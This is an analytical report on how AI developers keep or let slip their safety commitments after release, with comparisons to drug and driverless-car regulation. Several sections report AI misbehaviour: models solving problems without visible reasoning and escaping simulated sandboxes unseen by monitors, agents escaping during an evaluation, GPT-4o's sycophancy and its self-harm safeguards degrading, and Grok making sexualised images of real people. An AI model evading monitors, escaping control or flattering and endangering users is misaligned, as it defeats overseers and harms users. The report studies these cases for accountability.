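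Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot show how much the commitments changed their behaviour. A single survey also cannot show whether compliance was rising or falling by the end of 2024.

### Safety reports that came after the launch

A promise to publish is easier to check, because outsiders can compare the publication date with the release date. The table covers six releases. Its main sources are TIME, the companies' own system cards, and two Fortune articles by Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) and *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

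| Model or product | Public release | First safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, with detailed test results on April 28 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI said there would be none | "Not a frontier model" |
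| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated August 20 | No reply to Fortune; an adviser said xAI had run tests |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Card dated November 17 | None needed |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | None at launch, but a card later | None given at launch |

Google's case drew the most criticism. Google had promised the White House a report on each major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and it advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2, eight days after the release, Google said a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, its head of product for Gemini said that Google publishes model cards when a model goes into full production, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental. But Google had already made the model available to all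 of its hundreds of millions of free users.

The first model card had only a brief section on safety. The April 28 update, published more than a month after the public could use the model, reported that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. Google said it had finished its safety tests before the release, so it already had results to publish, which makes the delay harder to excuse.

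Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". That is defensible on the wording, because neither the White House promise nor the similar one from Seoul sets a deadline. Even PauseAI, the campaign group behind an open letter that 60 British parliamentarians signed in August 2025, said only that the delay violated the "spirit" of the Seoul commitment on assessing risks. In the letter, PauseAI asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish future safety reports on a fixed timetable. Both changes would fix gaps. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) ties the full technical report to "general availability", and Google decides when that begins.

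OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report was that its reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. Whether the company broke the White House promise depends on the meaning of "current". The July 2023 text covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 as one example of that frontier. The promise almost certainly covered GPT-4.1 if "current" means July 2023, but probably didn't if the frontier moves as new models come out. The second reading seems more natural, but under it a company could release a widely used model without a safety report whenever a stronger one already exists.

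xAI never signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered whether the tests had shown a need for more safeguards. Nobody outside the company could answer that. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries a date about six weeks after the launch. TIME still reported at the end of August that there was no safety report, so xAI either put the card online after that date or did so with little publicity.

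The company then improved for a while. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out the same month as the model, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But in July 2026 the company, by then trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without a card or safety benchmarks, according to Forkast, and published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* only later. Inexperience does not explain the lapse, because the company already knew how to produce a card for a launch.

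These delays fit the idea that a company has less reason to keep a promise after a milestone. Before a launch, an unfinished safety report can hold up the product if the company insists on publishing both together. After the launch, the report no longer delays anything, and staff have the next model to work on. Google's record also shows that pressure can work after a release. The company went from no model card to a short one, then to 17 pages of test results, and then to a longer report in late June. Public criticism may have replaced some of the incentive the launch removed, but the results still came too late for anyone who wanted to read them before using the model.

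### Frameworks and government testing

One promise in the Seoul commitments had a clear deadline. The sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 were to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. That means about five at most had one when the year began, so most frameworks appeared close to the deadline or after it.

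METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so at least four of the sixteen signatories had still not published one ten months after the deadline. The shortfall is larger if any of the twelve had not signed in Seoul. xAI met the deadline only with a document it labelled a draft. Mistral, another signatory, had not disclosed any risk thresholds when Wan and colleagues scored it in 2025, although thresholds are central to the Seoul promise. Even so, the deadline probably helped. A framework is a single document due by a set date, whereas system cards are due with every new model and the promise to publish them sets no date.

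Companies were slower to give governments access to models before release. Most of the developers that had promised this access at Bletchley Park had reportedly not provided it by April 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly, and Anthropic gave it new models before and after their release.

Google's practice was less consistent. It had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute, but in spring 2025 it would not say whether it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August it told TIME that the institute had received the model, but only after the public release. Testing after release can still find problems, but it can't inform the decision to release. PauseAI considered Google's earlier silence an explicit breach of the Seoul promise to explain how governments take part in assessing risks. That accusation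 is stronger than the one about lateness, because Google had refused to answer a direct question about the government's involvement.

By 2026 the US government was intervening in model releases rather than only waiting for companies to offer access. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on July 9. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, and the company later released them again. These interventions achieved more than the Bletchley promise had, but because the government pressed for them, they are poor evidence that companies have become better at keeping voluntary promises.

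### What the Transparency Index can say about change

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest to a repeated measurement. Its researchers, two of whom also worked on the White House study, score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

That fall in scores does not measure how much less companies disclosed, because the index itself changed in 2025. Only nine of its 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were derived from older ones and 55 were new. The researchers made several indicators stricter because companies had been earning points for useless statements, such as that a language model can generate text. The set of companies also changed. In 2024 every company prepared its own report for the index, which let it reveal information that was not yet public, but in 2025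 only seven of the thirteen did. The researchers compiled the other six reports themselves, and those scored about half as much on average as the seven that companies prepared.

Comparing only the nine companies scored in both years removes one of these problems. Seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, but IBM rose from 64 to 95, so the stricter indicators did not force every score down. They could still have lowered some companies' scores more than others. Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, had also stopped preparing its own report.

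Individual disclosures are better evidence, because the question stays the same from year to year. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of request that Llama 2 should refuse, but published neither such a list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how the company detected misuse and warned, suspended or banned users, while its card for o3 gave far less detail. Wan and colleagues offer these as examples, so they show that some companies became less open but not how common this was. Most of the examples don't involve a broken promise. No company had committed to naming its cloud provider, for example.

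The part of the index closest to the White House and Seoul promises gives much the same result as the earlier study. Twelve of the thirteen companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities in 2025. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both evaluated risks before release and published the results at release.

Companies were less open about what happens once a model is in use than about most other topics. They averaged 25% on data about usage and 29% on the model's impact, and none gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model. Erosion after release would show up while a model is in use. Neither study follows one company through a launch, as the Abu Dhabi researchers followed a hospital through its inspection. Repeating the White House study would be a start, since its researchers published the reasons and sources for all 480 scores. They could score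 the same companies on the same 30 indicators just before a major release and several months after it.

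## What happens to a model's safeguards after release

A system card describes a model at about the time of its launch, but the developer usually keeps changing the model afterwards, often under the same name. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training, so by April 2025 the safety tests from the launch applied to a version of the model that ChatGPT no longer used.

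The developer of a product like ChatGPT can change it by training the model or by changing the parts around the model. Customers can also change those parts.

| Part | A change after release | What an earlier test may no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further on user feedback | How it answers, and what it refuses |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) | The developer adds or deletes a few lines | Its tone, and the subjects it will discuss |
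| Tools | The model can now browse the web or run code | How much damage a bad answer can do |
| Filters | An engineer raises the threshold for blocking | The share of dangerous requests that get through |
| Usage rules | The company permits something it used to forbid | Which requests count as misuse |
| Customers | A business fine-tunes the model on its own data | Whether the refusals survive |

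Any of these changes can also make a product safer. But several take only hours to make, and a developer is unlikely to repeat months of testing for a new line in a system prompt.

### From a proposed update to a decision on testing

In the same post, OpenAI described how it reviewed ChatGPT updates in spring 2025:

1. Staff propose changes, such as a new source of training data, and test each one separately.
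2. They combine the promising changes into one candidate model.
3. They run automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and experienced model designers spend time talking to the candidate.
4. They run safety evaluations. A failure can block the launch, but the blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users.
5. If the model is "potentially frontier", they also test whether it could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons.
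6. A small number of users try the candidate, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.
7. OpenAI decides whether to launch.

The fifth step determines whether staff repeat the tests originally used to clear the model. They have to judge whether an update could matter before they have the test results they would need to find out.

### Rules for testing again

Safety frameworks differ on when to reassess a model. Microsoft does so every six months, Anthropic's 2025 policy relied mainly on how much a model had grown, and OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a list of significant changes. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 makes follow-up after release largely optional.

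A calendar rule is the easiest for outsiders to check, but at GPT-4o's pace two or three major updates would go out between six-monthly assessments. A list of significant changes works only if staff recognise a change as significant. A growth rule adjusts to the pace of development, but its results depend heavily on which version the developer measures from.

Suppose a developer must retest a model when a new version scores 30% higher than the previous one on a capability measure. The developer then releases five updates, each scoring 8% higher than the one before.

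| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last tested version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 26% |
| 4 | 8% | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 47% |

Each 8% update is well below 30%, so the developer never has to test again, yet after five updates the model is 47% above the last tested version (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47). If increases were measured from the last tested version, the fourth update would require a test because the total would reach 36%, and the fifth would be only 8% above the new baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy took this approach, comparing each model with the last *fully* tested one. Full tests matter because a developer that counted quick checks as tests could reset the baseline with every update.

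Even a well-written growth rule can miss risks. A model that scores 80 out of 100 can never gain 30%, because that would take it to 104. An average can also hide a big jump in one dangerous subject. The rule also doesn't trigger a test if the model stays the same while attackers improve, which is why Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep verifying safeguards throughout a model's life. A better rule would require a test after a set amount of growth or a set period, whichever comes first. Regulators could also approve a plan for routine changes in advance, and outsiders could check whether the developer followed it.

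All of these rules could miss a change in how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, and the problem with GPT-4o in April 2025 was a change in behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

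OpenAI approved the launch because the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked the model, even though some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company later called this the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI does not identify the person or committee responsible. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process included no test for it.

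The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new training reward. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night staff edited the system prompt, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had given users little notice of the change because it considered the update too subtle to announce.

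This was a lapse in practice, and OpenAI corrected it within days. It then made stronger promises than before, saying it would announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when usage figures looked good. Its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that last promise.

### The self-harm rules in the Raine lawsuit

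A more serious accusation concerns the same model. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. The sycophantic update came two weeks later, so it played no part. His parents sued OpenAI that August and amended the complaint in October to allege that the company had deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025) presents the parents' side.

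*OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) compares three versions of OpenAI's published guidelines for ChatGPT. In July 2022, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm with a reply like "I can't answer that." In May 2024, just before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction that the model "should not change or quit the conversation" and a rule that it "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, calls the two instructions contradictory.

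The first alleged loosening did happen, in that OpenAI stopped requiring a flat refusal. It is harder to say whether this made users less safe. A refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to, and the 2024 text also told the model to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources. A model that stays in the conversation has many more chances both to help and to do harm, so after the change, users' safety depended heavily on how reliably the model followed the second rule.

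The evidence for the second alleged loosening is weaker. The plaintiffs' side argues that in February 2025 OpenAI downgraded its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care in risky situations, and left suicide off its list of disallowed content. The list does omit self-harm, but Ostrovsky describes it as new, so OpenAI may not have removed anything from it. The phrase about risky situations is a section heading in the rules that OpenAI (2025) published on February 12, and that section still contains the ban in the same words as before. In an example there, the model refuses to discuss methods and points the user to a crisis line. OpenAI also ranked the ban above the instruction to stay in the conversation, which resolves, at least on paper, the contradiction that Edelson describes.

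OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) includes a note that presents the February revision as a commitment to customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails still in place. The note does not mention self-harm. Readers had to compare the versions themselves, and the family's lawyers did so only after his death.

The allegations about ChatGPT's behavior are more troubling than those about OpenAI's written rules. If the conversations went as the family describes, ChatGPT repeatedly broke a rule that OpenAI had kept in place. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his chats as self-harm content. Flagging messages does little to protect a user if it doesn't lead to any action. According to the plaintiffs' side, OpenAI acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that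 its safeguards can "degrade" over long conversations. If so, a safeguard could pass a test of short exchanges and still fail in ordinary use, even if no one had changed it.

The plaintiffs' side also points out that his use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, after the February revision. One person's history cannot show that the revision caused the increase, because a worsening crisis could produce the same pattern. It is also unclear who at OpenAI approved either change, and why. The company did not respond to Ostrovsky's request for comment. No court has settled whether OpenAI is liable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families still arguing in San Francisco in late 2026 over whether the law can hold the company responsible.

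After the lawsuit, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards on a product already in use, without a new model. It promised better protection in long conversations, and in December 2025 it added principles for users under 18 to its rules. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI said that with teenagers its models take extra care over self-harm, body image, dangerous activities and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. These protections applied to users who gave their age as under 18 when they signed up, and through parental controls, so a teenager who lied about his age and had no parent using those controls could miss them.

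### Grok's image editing

Grok, xAI's chatbot, can post replies and pictures publicly on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Grok complied, and some of the people in the pictures were minors. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. A new feature that made it easy to edit any picture on X, rather than a new model, seems to have set this off. It is unclear who approved the feature or what tests, if any, were done before its release.

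Grok's sexualised images of women appeared in public replies on X, where the women could see them, so the problem was discovered without an audit. On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation in those replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them. Within a week, under pressure from several governments, X said it had blocked such edits of real people for all users, but journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still get some sexualised images.

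Safety frameworks would have been little help here. A rule triggered by growth in capability would not have applied, because there was no such growth to measure. OpenAI's idea of reviewing significant new features fits the case better, but its framework, like the others, is meant for severe risks.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Developers increasingly use monitors to catch AI agents that misbehave. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. Reading the reasoning helps most if the agent can't do difficult tasks without writing its reasoning out. That assumption was fairly safe for earlier models but is becoming less so.

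On December 2, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and their results come from its testing of models before release. In one experiment, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

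In another experiment, the researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. They tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model scored 32%, so the upward trend isn't steady. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, which made up 64% of its total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

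These results matter when a developer applies an old safety argument to a model it no longer fits, but they don't make the old evidence wrong about the old models. Developers rely heavily on the argument that they can monitor a model through its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. It also found that reinforcement learning can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Developers use reinforcement learning in updates too, so an update could weaken a monitor without raising any capability score. The paper warns that its measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

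Disclosure helps if it is specific enough. Two days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change, and OpenAI had acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor. A developer could go further and state when its evidence would expire. For example, it might say that its safety argument based on readable reasoning no longer holds once a model can solve ten-minute problems without writing anything down. On the institute's figures, the earlier models would have stayed within that limit and Astra would have exceeded it by a factor of four.

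### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in a day because the model ran on servers under its control. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this. Anyone who downloads the weights can copy them, store them offline and pass them on. Deleting the original from a website doesn't remove those copies, and the developer usually doesn't know who has them. The developer can revoke a licence or threaten to sue, but this only works on people who can be identified and have something to lose.

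Publishing the weights also removes most of the safeguards. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, and people who run the model on their own hardware don't have to recreate them. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but a user can weaken or remove them with further training. If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the people it is most worried about have no reason to install it. CBS News reported the resulting weaknesses in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

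A downloaded model does have an advantage for people worried about quiet changes, because it stays the same until its owner alters it. Researchers can test the exact version that people are using, repeat one another's experiments years later, and be sure that the developer has not loosened its safeguards in the meantime. Outsiders could do none of this with GPT-4o, whose behaviour could change over a weekend.

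Testing a model before an open release is therefore much harder, because the test has to cover whatever people may do with the weights for as long as copies exist, including with software and training methods that nobody has invented yet. Governments and defenders can still learn about a danger if the model is tested again two years later. The developer may also decide to hold back the weights of its next model as a result, but it cannot recall the ones it has already published.

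## Approvals granted on conditions

A conditional approval is permission to proceed that depends on the holder meeting certain duties afterwards. When a developer can still restrict a released model, a regulator can use such an approval to allow an early release and demand more evidence later. Drug regulators have granted conditional approvals for more than thirty years, so their record can be measured, but AI developers have received only a handful.

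### The parts of a conditional approval

Suppose a regulator lets Larkspur, the invented company with the biology filter, release its model in January. The approval has six parts:

1. *Permission.* Larkspur may sell the model to the public.
2. *Duty.* An outside team must spend four weeks attacking the filter.
3. *Deadline.* The regulator must have the results by December 31.
4. *Evidence that counts.* The team's best attack must get fewer than 5% of a fixed set of dangerous requests past the filter.
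5. *Judge.* The regulator decides whether the results meet that standard.
6. *Default.* Something has to happen on January 1 if no results have arrived.

The default is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether the other five parts matter. Suppose the model has a year of sales left at the deadline, worth $10 million a month, and the testing and any repairs would cost $10 million. If the approval lapses unless Larkspur provides proof, missing the deadline would cost the company $120 million, so the company pays for the tests.

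If the approval continues until someone revokes it, the regulator has to open a case, hear Larkspur's objections and perhaps defend its decision in court. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the regulator tries to revoke the approval, and that doing so takes nine months. Larkspur then risks only the last three months of sales. Its expected loss is 0.25 × $30 million, or $7.5 million, so it saves money by ignoring the duty. The duty and the deadline are the same as in the first version, but now Larkspur benefits from delay.

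Automatic expiry also has a weakness, because the regulator can extend the deadline. It will want to if millions of people use the model and the tests are nearly finished. European conditional drug approvals last one year, but companies can renew them repeatedly. Still, an approval with an expiry date continues only if somebody signs an extension, rather than by default.

### Accelerated drug approval

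The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses accelerated approval to get drugs for serious illnesses to patients sooner. It accepts a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit, such as a longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, as *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* explains. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants regular approval. If it fails or never finishes, the FDA may withdraw the drug, which stays on sale until then.

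Confirmatory trials were often late. In a study of 177 such trials for approvals granted between January 2012 and July 2021, 54% missed their due date, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Manufacturers had reported the delay in advance for only 8% of the late trials. Among trials for conditions other than cancer, 93% were late. The health department's inspector general found in 2022 that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials, according to MedCity News.

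The delays matter more because many of these drugs are not later shown to help patients. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 63% had become regular approvals, but only 43% had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better. The two figures differ because the FDA sometimes accepts another surrogate measure as confirmation, so a company can meet its condition without showing that its drug has either benefit.

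The regulator's discretion also matters. The FDA gave Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, accelerated approval in 2023 and full approval a year later, even though its confirmatory trial had missed its main goal (Precision Medicine Online, *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*). Several children died after treatment, which raised questions about the therapy's safety and efficacy (ICER, *Strengthening the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026).

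Because approval stands until it is withdrawn, a drug can stay approved for years after a trial finds no benefit. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011, and a large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, the maker asked for a hearing, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a company's confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and a shorter procedure for withdrawing drugs. The power over trials was the bigger change. FDA official Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay told a conference that the agency had always held that these trials should be under way, but that if a drug met all the other criteria, "we couldn't say no" (reported by RAPS).

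Companies seem to have responded. Ten of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial at least under way, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. The FDA has also turned down applications whose trials were not far enough along. An early start may help, as *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished faster when companies had started them before approval. This is only an association, and companies that believe in their drug may start sooner.

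Withdrawing an approval is still hard. The FDA first used the shorter procedure in February 2024, on the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, more than two years after a trial had suggested that the drug shortened lives. Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer centre, called the withdrawal "arduous". Part of that delay came before the reform, so a better example is Tazverik, another cancer drug, which lost its approvals in June 2026 after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem, according to IntuitionLabs.

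It is too early to say whether fewer trials now finish late. Cancer drugs that reached regular approval waited a median of about three years for it, so many trials for drugs approved since the reform are still running. Overdue trials have not disappeared. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano set out to count the patients affected by them as of January 2026.

The record of conditional drug approvals suggests that AI regulators should require the work to start before release, while they can still refuse approval. Larkspur's regulator would do better to require a signed contract with the outside team in January than to threaten revocation in December.

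### Approving changes in advance

Accelerated approval deals with a product that stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, but AI products also change. The same 2022 law lets the manufacturer of an AI medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing each one, and assess the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

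For example, the plan for a hypothetical device that flags bleeding in brain scans might let the maker retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as it still catches 95% of bleeds in a test set that the developers have never seen. If a retrained version catches only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker also can't start selling the device for use on children, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

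A plan would fix one problem with how OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT updates in 2025, when staff judged case by case whether an update needed the most serious tests. The plan settles that question while no launch depends on the answer. It also limits how far updates can move in total from the last approved standard, so small changes can't add up unnoticed.

Writing a plan is much harder for a chatbot, because people use it for almost anything. A plan for GPT-4o written in early 2024 would probably not have included a test for sycophancy, since OpenAI's launch process still had no such test a year later. Plans would work better for the parts around a model. For example, a developer could have permission to adjust its biology filter as often as it liked, as long as the share of dangerous requests getting through stayed below a fixed limit, though someone would still have to check the developer's figures.

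### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The most important conditional approval that an AI developer has received allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected, but both agreed not to in return for about 20 commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

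The main commitments appear in California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
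- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission.

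These conditions are stronger than a safety framework in one respect, because OpenAI can't rewrite them alone. California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the agreement contains no schedule of penalties, and nothing lapses if OpenAI fails to comply. Before the restructuring, the attorneys general could withhold their approval, which OpenAI badly wanted. Now they would have to persuade a court to act against a company with many new shareholders.

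The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. Nearly all of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

The fullest account of compliance comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. In September 2026 it reviewed 20 commitments and could confirm OpenAI's compliance with only five. It rated OpenAI "presumed compliant" on another eight, where it found no sign of a breach but had little or no direct evidence of compliance. It rated three potentially noncompliant, one partly met and one uncertain. The other two were not yet due.

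The best evidence that the conditions work comes from the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and had met no resistance. In other cases, its requests for more data caused a delay. He gave few details, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problems were. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to oversee the company.

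OpenAI met the deadline for the second director about six weeks early. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then working for the government, to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this satisfied the condition but calls it the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. That criticism applies more to the condition than to OpenAI, because the attorneys general asked for only two separate directors.

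The break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI's models escaped during a safety evaluation, the kind of activity the committee oversees, and the public does not know what the committee had heard about earlier escapes. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses whether or not they have signed an agreement. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

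According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has been transparent about the incident. No court has ruled on this. But the 2025 agreement already entitled California to quarterly meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. If the complaint is accurate, the state did not learn what it needed to know from those meetings.

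### Permits for driverless cars

California quickly took back permission it had given a driverless car company. In August 2023 the state allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were.

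The department said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash. It never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

The department placed a narrower restriction on Waymo, Google's sister company. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a Bay Area freeway (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", but let them keep driving on city streets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).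 Waymo then also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are outside California's authority (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Until November 11, Waymo's cars could use the freeways unless the state intervened. They are now barred until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

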